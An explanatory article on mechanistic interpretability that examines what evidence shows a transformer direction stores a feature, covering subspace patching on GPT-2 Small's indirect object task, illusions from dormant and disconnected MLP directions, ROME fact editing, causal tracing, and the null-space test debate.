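# What evidence shows that a direction stores a feature in a transformer

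## What does it mean to say that a direction stores a feature?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts. Much of their research concerns the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They often claim that a transformer stores some feature of its input, such as which of two people a sentence names first, in one "direction" of its internal activity. They usually support this claim with a patch, in which they copy the value along that direction from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers use "stores" for several different claims, and how much a patch proves depends on which one they mean.

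### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, the language model in the main example below, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. An *activation* is the vector that the model computes for one input at one layer and token position.

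Each token position has a running sum called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads this sum, computes something from it and adds the result. Because layers only add to the sum, layer 7's contribution is still part of it when layer 9 reads it, though layer 8 may add something that cancels that contribution.

Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes a query and a key. The dot products of the query with the keys at that position and earlier ones determine how much attention each position gets. The head then transforms what those positions hold, weights the results by attention, and adds them to the residual stream at the query's position. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer. "Head 9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

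An MLP layer, by contrast, processes each position separately. In GPT-2 Small it expands the 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden activations, and a matrix called the down-projection turns these back into 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. The hidden activations reach the rest of the model only through that matrix.

A *direction* is a vector v of length 1 in the space of activations. The value of an activation h along it is the dot product v·h. A direction can correspond to a single neuron, with one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, or it can mix all 768 numbers. The direction's *complement* is everything orthogonal to v.

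### Why researchers expect features to be directions

The idea that a direction stores a feature is older than the transformer. In 2013, researchers found that in the word vectors of some language models, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if moving a fixed distance in one direction changed a word's gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that this pattern held unevenly. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

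The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises the idea to a network's internal activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

where x is the input, each ρ is the value of one feature on that input, and each w is the direction that belongs to the feature. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions.

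The architecture gives one reason to expect this. A layer reads an activation mostly by matrix multiplication, which takes the dot product of the activation with each row of the matrix, so a later layer can pick up a feature that lies along one direction in a single step. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) rely on such an argument for attention heads in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Only a normalisation step, which is nearly linear in practice, and a matrix multiplication come between the residual stream and a head's attention scores. Mathematical results also show that the usual training objective favours linear structure. However, Lee and colleagues point out that these results cover only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear features in the middle of the network, a mismatch that nobody has explained.

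The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name one model, one place in it, one feature and one distribution of inputs. The result can depend on exactly how the feature is defined. In a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white, but 99% at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's.

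### Patching, ablation and probing

A patch along a direction involves two runs of the model. The *base run* is the one that the researcher changes, and the *source run* supplies the new value. At the chosen place, the researcher replaces the base activation by

patched h = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

The term in brackets is the difference between the two runs' activations along v, and the formula moves the base activation along v by that amount. The model then computes its remaining layers from the patched activation.

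In a two-dimensional example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (2, 1) and h_source = (1, 8). The base value along v is 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2, and the source value is 0.6·1 + 0.8·8 = 7. The difference is 5, so the patched activation is (2, 1) + 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). Its value along v is now 7, as in the source run. Its value along the orthogonal direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still −1, as in the base run, while the source run has 4. The subspace patch therefore produces a vector that occurred in neither run, whereas a *whole-activation patch* would have replaced (2, 1) with (1, 8).

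The same operation works for several directions at once. If P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace they span, the patched activation is (I − P)h_base + P·h_source, where I is the identity matrix. For a single direction, P equals vvᵀ, and the expression reduces to the formula above. Researchers can choose v by hand or train it. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) searches for the subspace whose patches produce outputs that best match a hypothesis's predictions.

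*Ablation* removes an activation's component along v instead of importing another value. In the example, setting the value along v to zero turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). Zero is an arbitrary choice, and later layers may depend on the usual average value, so researchers often substitute the mean over many inputs or the value from a random other input.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts the feature from activations without changing the run. The researcher trains it on one set of inputs and scores it on a separate set, a procedure that *Conditional probing* (2021) formalises. In the two-dimensional example, a probe could check whether v·h exceeds 4.5, which separates the two runs.

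### The running example

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, John passed the salt to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out much of how GPT-2 Small does this. They measured its performance by the *logit difference*, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one, which equals the log odds between the two. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the same task, presumably because it scores the answers more strictly or uses other sentences.

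The circuit that Wang and colleagues found consists of 26 attention heads. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before and write information about its earlier position into the residual stream. At the last token, "to", four *S-Inhibition heads* in layers 7 and 8 (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and copy that information there. The *Name Mover heads* form their queries from the resulting residual stream, so they attend much more to "Mary" than to the first "John", and they copy the name they attend to into the output. The three main Name Movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the circuit also includes backups for them in layers 9 to 11.

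The S-Inhibition heads write two signals. The token signal amounts to "avoid John", and the position signal to "avoid the name in second place". To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' output with their output on sentences where only one signal differed. Randomizing the token signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Inverting the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher logit. The formula 2.31p + 0.99t, which gives the position signal more than twice the weight of the token signal, approximates the measured logit differences with a mean error of 7% of the original difference. Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and t is the same for the token signal, or 0 for a random name.

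Makelov and colleagues treated the position signal as a two-valued feature and looked for the direction that carries it. A natural place to look is the residual stream at the last token after layer 8, between the heads that write the signal and those that read it. They patched between pairs of prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both, but the name to avoid, "John", comes second in the first prompt and first in the second. If v carries the signal, patching along v should make the Name Movers avoid the wrong position, and the model should answer "John". The *interchange accuracy* is the share of patches that produce this result. A finer measure is the fraction of the logit difference that the patch removes. 0% means the patch has no effect, and anything over 100% means that, on average,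 the model gives the wrong name the higher logit.

The circuit is a good but imperfect reference point. On its own it reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently. Wang and colleagues largely set aside the MLP layers after finding that the model still did the task well when any single one except the first was removed. They also could not say exactly what the position signal encodes. Lengthening the sentence openings did not change the result, which suggests that the signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than an absolute position. Within any one sentence template, the order of the names fixes that distance, so patching between two such sentences cannot show whether the signal encodes order or distance.

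### Four claims under one word

Suppose that a researcher now announces that direction v, in the residual stream after layer 8, stores the order of the names. The announcement could mean any of the following:

- The order can be decoded there: a probe can tell from the activation which name came first.
- The model uses the order there: its answer depends on that information at that place.
- Direction v and no other carries the order.
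- The model writes and reads the order there: the S-Inhibition heads set the value along v, and the Name Mover heads respond to it.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. An activation may contain a lot of information that no later part of the model uses. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the formation of a representation from its use, and hold that a probe can support only a claim about formation. A model may also use a feature at some place while keeping a second copy of it along another direction, which makes the claim about v alone false even though the claim about use is true.

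Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, in a scale of six levels for claims about features:

- **L1, representation.** Some decoder predicts the feature from the activation better than a predictor that does not see the activation.
- **L2, accessibility.** A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance.
- **L3, identification.** The researcher has recovered the feature directions themselves from a sample of activations, leaving open only their order, sign and scale.
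- **L4, functional substitution.** The rest of the model behaves as before when a reconstruction from the recovered features takes the activation's place.
- **L5, causal deployment.** Removing or changing the feature moves the model's behaviour, and does so through the pathway that the claim names.
- **L6, mechanistic faithfulness.** The account correctly predicts what happens under changes to which nobody fitted it, both inside the model and in its output.

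The kind of decoder stated in L2 matters. The measure in L2 is R², which is 1 minus the decoder's mean squared error divided by the variance of the feature. Shi and colleagues give the example of two independent features, each present with probability p, that share a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads positive values of h as f₁ and negative values as f₂ is wrong only when both features are present, and its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 for p = 0.05. No linear decoder gets above 0.5, however rare the features are. A poor score for a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

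The levels sort evidence by the question it answers, and meeting one level does not guarantee meeting those below it. A feature can be decodable even when the data do not determine its direction (L2 without L3), and a reconstruction can preserve the output without matching the original computation (L4 without L6). For the name order, a probe provides evidence for L1 and L2. The claim that v alone carries the name order is closest to L3. The claim that particular heads write and read it belongs to L5 because it describes a pathway, and also to L6 once it predicts results that the researcher had not yet seen.

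### When does an activation represent something?

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked the same question about brain states. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies their answers to language models. She divides a model at the place under study into an upstream system that produces the activation and a downstream system that turns it into the output. For activations to represent a property, she requires that they carry information about it, that the system use that information to perform its task, and that an activation be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. She offers these three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

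Carrying information about a feature is the easiest condition to satisfy. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines information as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H is entropy. If the two name orders are equally common, an activation that settles the order carries one bit about it. For theories that equate representation with carrying information, a good probe is already strong evidence, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives this as the reason probes are philosophically interesting. But almost everything carries information about something. In Yetman's example, a street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but no one would say that it represents the ink. He therefore also requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so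 enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the internal state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The criterion that a representation must be able to be wrong is more contested. Harding includes it because representations should help to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In IOI, for example, GPT-2 Small wrongly ranks "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time when an extra sentence repeats Mary's name too. One possible explanation is that the position signal then takes the wrong value, which makes sense only if the signal can be wrong. Yetman drops the criterion, arguing that accuracy and success do not reliably go together. A map that shows only the highways correctly still serves a driver who stays on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for studying beliefs.

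The criterion is useful for experiments on directions because a patch deliberately produces an error. The patch gives the activation the value that belongs to the other name order, and the researcher checks whether the model uses that value. In her account of error, Harding also requires that an incorrect representation mislead the downstream system when that system interacts with it *in the usual way*, a condition that bears directly on this experiment.

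A single successful patch provides evidence about whether the model uses v. It shows that the two runs differ along v and that, for the tested sentences, a change along v can change the output. Lee and colleagues would count this as use for any feature that a linear probe can decode, because their definition requires only that the intervention produce the matching change in output. That definition is too broad, because Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can also succeed on a direction that the model does not normally use. The L5 standard also requires the effect to run through the pathway that the claim names, which the output of one patch cannot show. One patch also cannot rule out a second direction that carries the same feature, or identify the heads that write to v and read from it.

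## How can patching a direction work when the model does not use it?

A patch along v succeeds only if the two runs differ along v and later parts of the model respond to a change along it. A direction that the model uses to carry a feature meets both conditions, but Makelov and colleagues showed that v can also meet them if it is a mix of two unrelated directions, one that varies with the feature and one that can affect the output.

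### Disconnected and dormant directions

A *disconnected direction* varies with the feature, but no later part of the model uses it, so changing the value along it never changes the output. A *dormant direction* can change the output, but its value hardly varies on normal inputs. Copying in the value from another normal input therefore does almost nothing, while a value outside the normal range can have a large effect. Whether a direction is dormant depends on which inputs count as normal, since a direction that never varies on IOI sentences may vary a great deal on other text.

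Let v_disc and v_dorm be two such directions, orthogonal and of length 1, and let v be their normalised sum:

v = (v_disc + v_dorm)/√2

The two runs have nearly the same value along v_dorm, so any difference between them along v comes from v_disc:

v·h_source − v·h_base = (1/√2) v_disc·(h_source − h_base)

The patch moves the base activation along v by this amount. Since v contains both directions, the activation moves along both:

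patched h = h_base + ½ [v_disc·(h_source − h_base)] (v_disc + v_dorm)

The movement along v_dorm affects later layers, while the movement along v_disc does not. The movement along v_dorm is half as large as the difference between the runs along v_disc. Patching along either direction alone does not produce this effect, because a patch along v_disc has no effect on later layers and a patch along v_dorm replaces a value with a nearly identical one.

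Patching along v has the strongest effect when v weights v_disc and v_dorm equally. If v = cos α·v_disc + sin α·v_dorm, patching changes the activation along v_dorm by cos α·sin α times the difference between the two runs along v_disc. With a larger share of v_disc, the runs differ more along v, but less of the resulting change lies along v_dorm. The product cos α·sin α peaks at α = 45°, where it equals ½.

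The hidden activations of an MLP layer are a natural place for such a pair, because they reach the rest of the model only through the down-projection matrix W. Any direction in the null space of W is disconnected, since W·v_disc = 0. Multiplying the patched activation by W gives the layer's new output:

W·(patched h) = W·h_base + ½ [v_disc·(h_source − h_base)] W·v_dorm

The patch makes the layer add a multiple of W·v_dorm to the residual stream, which it would otherwise hardly do on these inputs. If later attention heads use W·v_dorm as the signal for the feature, the model's answer changes as the researcher predicted.

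### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (x, 0, x), multiplies the three entries by the output weights (0, 2, 1), and adds the results. The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input.

Unit 1 varies with x but has an output weight of 0, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 has an output weight of 2 but is always 0, so it is dormant. Unit 3 carries the input to the output.

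Suppose the base input is 3 and the source input is 7. The hidden activations are (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). Patching unit 3 gives (3, 0, 7) and an output of 7, as expected.

Now take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out unit 3. The values along v are 3/√2 and 7/√2. The patch adds their difference times v, which is (4/√2)·(1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is (5, 2, 3), and the output is 0·5 + 2·2 + 1·3 = 7.

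| What the patch replaces | Hidden activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Unit 1 | (7, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Unit 2 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Unit 3 | (3, 0, 7) | 7 |
| The value along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (5, 2, 3) | 7 |
| The entire activation | (7, 0, 7) | 7 |

The result holds for any pair of inputs. Patching from x′ into x along v gives ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. Unit 3 keeps its base value, x, and unit 2 adds the remaining x′ − x by taking a value it never has on a normal input.

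We therefore cannot tell from the outputs alone whether a patch was made along v, to unit 3, or to the whole hidden activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching along v has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole hidden activation, so checking the size of the effect would not reveal a problem in this network.

On normal inputs the value along v is always unit 3's value divided by √2, and the patch breaks that relation. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that its own patches are reliable because its method divides activation space into subspaces that share as little information as possible, so that values from different runs can be combined without breaking such relations and creating off-distribution activations. This is a sensible precaution, but low shared information does not show whether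 the model uses a direction. Unit 1 holds a copy of unit 3's value, so unit 3 also shares all its information with its complement, yet the network uses unit 3.

In this small network, which direction looks genuine depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues rotate the axes of the hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes one of them. That axis then carries the input to the output, while (−1, 1, −2)/√6 is disconnected and (−1, 1, 1)/√3 is dormant. The old unit 3 is now a mixture of those two. A transformer is less symmetrical, because the corresponding rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP layer with those of the residual stream. Calling such patches illusions, as Makelov and colleagues do, therefore assumes that the boundaries between components are meaningful.

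### Why such directions should be common in MLP layers

When one component writes a feature to the residual stream and another reads it several layers later, an MLP layer in between receives the feature as part of its input, even if it doesn't use it. In IOI, the layer 8 MLP is in this position, after the S-Inhibition heads and before the Name Movers. Makelov and colleagues expect the hidden activations of most such layers to contain a direction that seems to carry the feature when patched, and they found one in layer 8. Their argument relies on two directions, one that can produce the effect and another that varies with the feature.

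Let r be the residual stream direction along which the two components communicate. The MLP layer can write to r if some hidden direction u satisfies W·u = r. In GPT-2 Small, W maps 3,072 hidden activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found that W has full rank in all 12 layers, with almost all singular values well above zero. The layer can therefore write to any direction in the residual stream, and u = W⁺r, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, is a hidden direction that can produce the effect. If the layer plays no part in the task, it does not normally write the feature to r, and u is dormant.

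The direction that varies with the feature comes from the null space of W, the set of directions that have no effect on W's output. W maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden space. Before the layer's nonlinearity, the hidden activations are roughly a linear function of the residual stream, so a feature that is linearly separable in the residual stream remains separable in these activations. The nonlinearity or the projection onto the null space could destroy this separation.

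Makelov and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 1,000 web texts and took activations from each layer in groups of four. For each group they computed the dot product (x₁ − x₂)·(x₃ − x₄), once with the activations before the nonlinearity and once with their null-space components after it. If the two products are proportional, the transformation preserves the geometry of the points up to scale. A linear regression on 250,000 groups per layer explained at least about 80% of the variance in every layer except layer 0. They also proved that exact proportionality would keep any two linearly separable classes separable.

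Two further experiments used the full hidden activations. In the first, linear regression on these activations predicted the residual stream's value along randomly chosen directions with an average R² of 0.71 on held-out data. In the second, Makelov and colleagues added or subtracted a small random vector in the residual stream and trained a classifier to tell from the hidden activations which they had done. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time when the vector was a tenth as long as the activation, and 83% of the time when it was a thousandth as long. These results show that information from the residual stream is still present after the nonlinearity. They are less direct evidence about the null space, since the hidden activations also include the part that affects W's output.

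The two directions are orthogonal, because W⁺r lies in the row space of W, and their sum is a direction of the kind the derivation above requires. The argument hardly depends on what the layer has learned, and Makelov and colleagues could train such a direction even in an MLP layer with random weights. However, the proof assumes an exact relation that the measurements support only approximately, and the measurements come from one small model. The argument also does not establish how large the effect is. The variation in the null space limits the effect of patching a direction of length 1, so the patch may shift the model's answer without reversing it.

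Such a pair is less likely in the residual stream. At each token position, the stream is the sum of everything the model has computed there so far, so an earlier component cannot send the feature around a patch at that position. When the patch is inside an MLP layer, the feature bypasses it through the residual stream.

### Patches that change stored facts

The same thing happens with facts a model learned in training. For example, a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" has stored two facts about locations. A researcher might patch the Eiffel Tower run with a value from the Colosseum run, see the answer change to "Rome", and conclude that the patched direction stores the location.

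Makelov and colleagues ran this experiment on GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. They took the first 1,000 entries of CounterFact, which pairs facts with false alternatives, kept the facts that the model recalled correctly, and formed 40 pairs of facts across eight relations. They patched an MLP layer's hidden activation at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower", where earlier research had found that the model retrieves the fact. They used DAS to find the direction, training it to raise the score of the other fact's answer relative to the correct one.

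The patches very often changed the answer. When Makelov and colleagues kept only the part of the direction in the row space of W, the effect disappeared. Replacing the layer's entire hidden activation also hardly changed the scores of the two answers. The null-space part closely resembled the difference between the activations for the two subjects, as expected if it supplies the variation between runs. Patching a layer can therefore change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome" even when the layer's normal activation has little effect on that choice.

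### From patches to weight edits

These patches are closely related to a method for permanently changing a fact. Rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, modifies the down-projection W of one MLP layer. It starts from a key k, a hidden activation that represents the subject, and a target t, an output of the layer that would make the model give the new answer. It then replaces W by

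W + abᵀ, with a = t − W·k and b = Σ⁻¹k/(kᵀΣ⁻¹k)

where Σ is the uncentred covariance matrix of the layer's hidden activations. Since b·k = 1, the edited layer's output for the key is W·k + a = t. For any other hidden activation h, the edit adds (b·h)a. Makelov and colleagues proved that, among rank-one edits that give t for k, this choice adds the least total variance to the layer's output, assuming normally distributed activations with mean zero and covariance Σ.

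A patch along v adds (v·h_source − v·h_base)W·v to the layer's output. A rank-one edit, which changes W to W + abᵀ, adds (b·h)a. Both add a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends linearly on the activation. For any one-dimensional patch, the rank-one edit with a = [v·(h_source − h_base)]W·v and any b for which b·h_base = 1 changes the output at the patched token in exactly the same way. Unlike the patch, the edit acts at every token, but when Makelov and colleagues converted their fact patches into edits, the difference between the patches' and edits' effects on the model's answers was negligible.

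Going from an edit to a patch is harder, because v must have length 1 and this limits the strength of the patch. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a related intervention that replaces h by h − (v·h)v and allows v any length. With a v of length 1, this would be ablation to zero. They set

v = αW⁺a + u

where α is a number that they tune and u lies in the null space of W. Then W·v = αa, so the intervention writes along the same vector as the ROME edit. The vector u has no influence on what the layer writes, but it helps to determine how strongly each activation triggers the writing. Choosing u well makes v·h follow ROME's b·h closely. As in the patches, the null space supplies the dependence on the input and the row space supplies the effect.

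In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, this intervention was very similar to ROME in its effect on the new answer's probability, in the direction it read from, and in how much it changed the layer's output overall. Without u, it almost never worked. Every *rewrite score* (the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase) was below 0.001.

Using a dormant direction is not a flaw in ROME, because an edit is meant to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the edited layer stored the original fact.

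### Does a successful edit show where the model stored the fact?

Experiments on this question predate the dormant-direction explanation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared ROME with *causal tracing*, the method Meng and colleagues had used to choose which layer to edit. Causal tracing adds random noise to the subject's token vectors so that the model no longer predicts the correct answer. It then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. In one example about the Space Needle, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring the activations at a place brings back much of the lost probability, that place should carry the fact.

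Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The usual editing methods target layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The editing method ROME still achieved an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

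Scores so close to the maximum leave tracing little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of success, with other editing methods, and when they erased or amplified a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing explained the most variance when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite the noise, a task designed to resemble tracing, but even then it explained only about 3% more.

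They proposed that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. They found this puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers usually ruins its performance, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. Dormant directions make the result less surprising. An MLP layer that has nothing to do with a fact can still write to directions in the residual stream that later layers read, and its hidden activations still distinguish one subject from another. Makelov and colleagues propose this as the mechanism. Their evidence is strongest in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, and they did not compare the strength of the null-space contribution with tracing results for individual facts.

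The mismatch could also come from causal tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt described the tower. The results tended to fall in a similar region but did not reliably identify one layer. The relationship between tracing and editing also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across the layers of one model, LLaDA, the tracing effect and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33 because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. Even the close match in LLaDA does not make editing success proof of storage, since edits in Dream succeeded without such a match.

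*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) avoids relying on tracing by comparing edits at different places. It studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used probes to select 16 heads and added a vector to their outputs to make the model's answers more truthful. With that method's vectors, editing the selected heads worked clearly better than editing random sets of 16, which looked like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

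Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning across all heads, but editing random sets often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well with the probe. The selected heads' earlier advantage had come largely from how the method calculated its vectors. They conclude that successful edits of this kind give "little to no evidence" that a place encodes the behaviour.

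This conclusion applies less directly to patches. A trained edit can introduce information from its training examples, but a patch along a direction fixed in advance can only copy a value that the model computed. DAS is an intermediate case because it copies such values but chooses the direction for its effect on the output. The experiment also concerns truthfulness, a broad behaviour that many parts of a model may contribute to. It still shows that comparison with random places is a fair test only if the researcher searches equally hard for a good edit at each of them.

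Recent research on model editing has not settled on how to interpret causal tracing. *Moir* (2026) still uses it to choose six adjacent layers to edit in each model, and takes a concentrated tracing effect as a sign of highly localized storage. But *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites evidence that editing later layers can work better than editing the early MLP layers that locate-then-edit methods usually target.

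Several authors also doubt that, after a successful edit, the model stores even the new fact the way it stores what it learned in training. *STEAM* (2025) points out that producing the new answer does not confirm that the model has integrated the fact with the rest of its knowledge. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* describes many edits as superficial because the model gives the new answer but cannot reliably reason from it. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) adds that edited facts often either fail to generalise or revert to the old answer under interference.

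Testing an edit's related consequences is therefore more demanding than testing the edited sentence. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a researcher could ask which country the tower is in. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), edits that succeed on the original prompt can also weaken when users ask natural questions, when the model answers freely, or after many edits in sequence. Makelov and colleagues did not run such tests on the near equivalence between ROME and one-dimensional interventions. They judged it by the edited answer's probability and the overall disturbance to the layer's output.

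## Does the effect survive when the part the model ignores is taken out?

A patch along a mix of a disconnected and a dormant direction depends on variation that later layers never receive. This is easy to check in an MLP layer, where the part of a hidden direction v that lies in the null space of the down-projection matrix W has no effect on the layer's output. A researcher can remove that part and patch along the rest. Makelov and colleagues used this null-space test to argue that a successful patch in the IOI task was misleading. Several developers of DAS replied that the test also rejects directions a network really uses.

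### Splitting the direction

Any hidden direction v is the sum of two orthogonal parts:

v = v_null + v_row

The part the model ignores, v_null, lies in the null space of W, so W·v_null = 0. The part it uses, v_row, lies in the row space of W, which contains every vector orthogonal to the null space.

Let Δ = h_source − h_base be the difference between the hidden activations of the two runs. Patching along v changes the layer's output by

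(v·Δ) W·v = (v_null·Δ + v_row·Δ) W·v_row

The ignored part affects how much of a vector the patch adds to the output, but not which vector it adds.

For the test, the researcher patches along the read part alone. Since v_row is shorter than 1, it first has to be divided by its length |v_row|. The output then changes by

(v_row·Δ / |v_row|²) W·v_row

Both patches add a multiple of the same vector, W·v_row, so the test compares the two multipliers. If the read part is dormant, the two runs have nearly the same value along it, so v_row·Δ is close to zero and the effect disappears when the ignored part is removed. If the multipliers are similar, the effect does not depend on the ignored part.

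### The layer 8 direction in the IOI task

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP at the last token, although earlier research had found no significant role for this layer in the task. They trained the direction on several hundred sentence pairs and tested it on sentences with a new template and new names, objects and places. On the test sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name about 91% of the time, with an average logit difference of about 3.3.

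| What the patch replaces | Average reduction in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The value along v | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The value along the read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The value along the ignored part | 0% | 0% |

The patch lost more than two thirds of its effect when the part the model ignores was removed. Replacing the layer's whole hidden activation even made the model slightly more confident of the correct name.

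The ignored part of v has a length of about 0.65 and the read part about 0.75, close to the equal mix that makes such a patch strongest. If the effect on the logit difference is proportional to the amount written, then by a rough estimate the read part supplies only about 16% of the difference along v between the two runs. It would have to supply about 56%, the square of its length, for the full effect to survive when the ignored part is removed.

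When Makelov and colleagues plotted the activations' values along each part, the part the model ignores separated sentences with "Mary and John" from those with "John and Mary" much more clearly than the part it reads. The part it reads did separate them a little, which explains why patching it had some effect.

They also looked at what the layer adds to the residual stream along the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names. This contribution normally depends only weakly on the order of the names. The patch makes it depend on the order strongly and in the opposite sense, so the layer now writes a signal that it hardly writes on its own.

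The result is similar for larger subspaces. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the same hidden activations reduced the logit difference by 62% and gave an interchange accuracy of 13%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its 100 basis vectors into an ignored part and a read part, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace they span. The reduction fell to 17% and the accuracy to 2%, even though this patch replaces everything the first one did and more. The 200-dimensional patch sets the two parts independently, so variation in the ignored part can no longer move the activation along the read part.

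### Did the patch succeed in the first place?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute that the patch succeeded. They judge a patch by its interchange accuracy, which was only 4.2% for this patch, while the model's accuracy on the task is about 91%. Their earlier research on Alpaca, another language model, had found directions with interchange accuracies of around 85%, even on kinds of input that the training had not covered. They therefore interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. When they repeated the search with their own software, they again got 4% in the MLP layer, compared with 70% in the residual stream after layer 8.

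They also object to measuring success by the percentage reduction in the logit difference, because that percentage can be large even when the model's behaviour has hardly changed. Suppose a model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and the other name 0.495. A patch that changes these probabilities to 0.5025 and 0.4975 reduces the logit difference by about 50%.

The example is correct, but GPT-2 Small is much more confident on IOI sentences than in the example. A logit difference of 3.3 means odds of about 27 to 1 for the correct name. Reducing the difference by 46.7% leaves about 1.8, so the model still prefers the correct name, at odds of roughly 6 to 1.

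Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference to interchange accuracy because a single component rarely decides the answer. Four heads write the position signal and three others do most of the reading, so replacing one head's contribution may well leave the answer unchanged. Three components that each reduced the logit difference by about half would together reverse it, but each would score near zero on interchange accuracy, so their joint importance would not show up.

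Interchange accuracy and logit difference suit different claims. Interchange accuracy is better for testing whether v alone determines which name the model gives, and Wu and colleagues are right that the MLP direction fails that test. The weaker claim is that the layer contributes to the position signal. A shift of nearly half the logit difference is not good evidence for this claim, although it looks like it, and the null-space test shows why.

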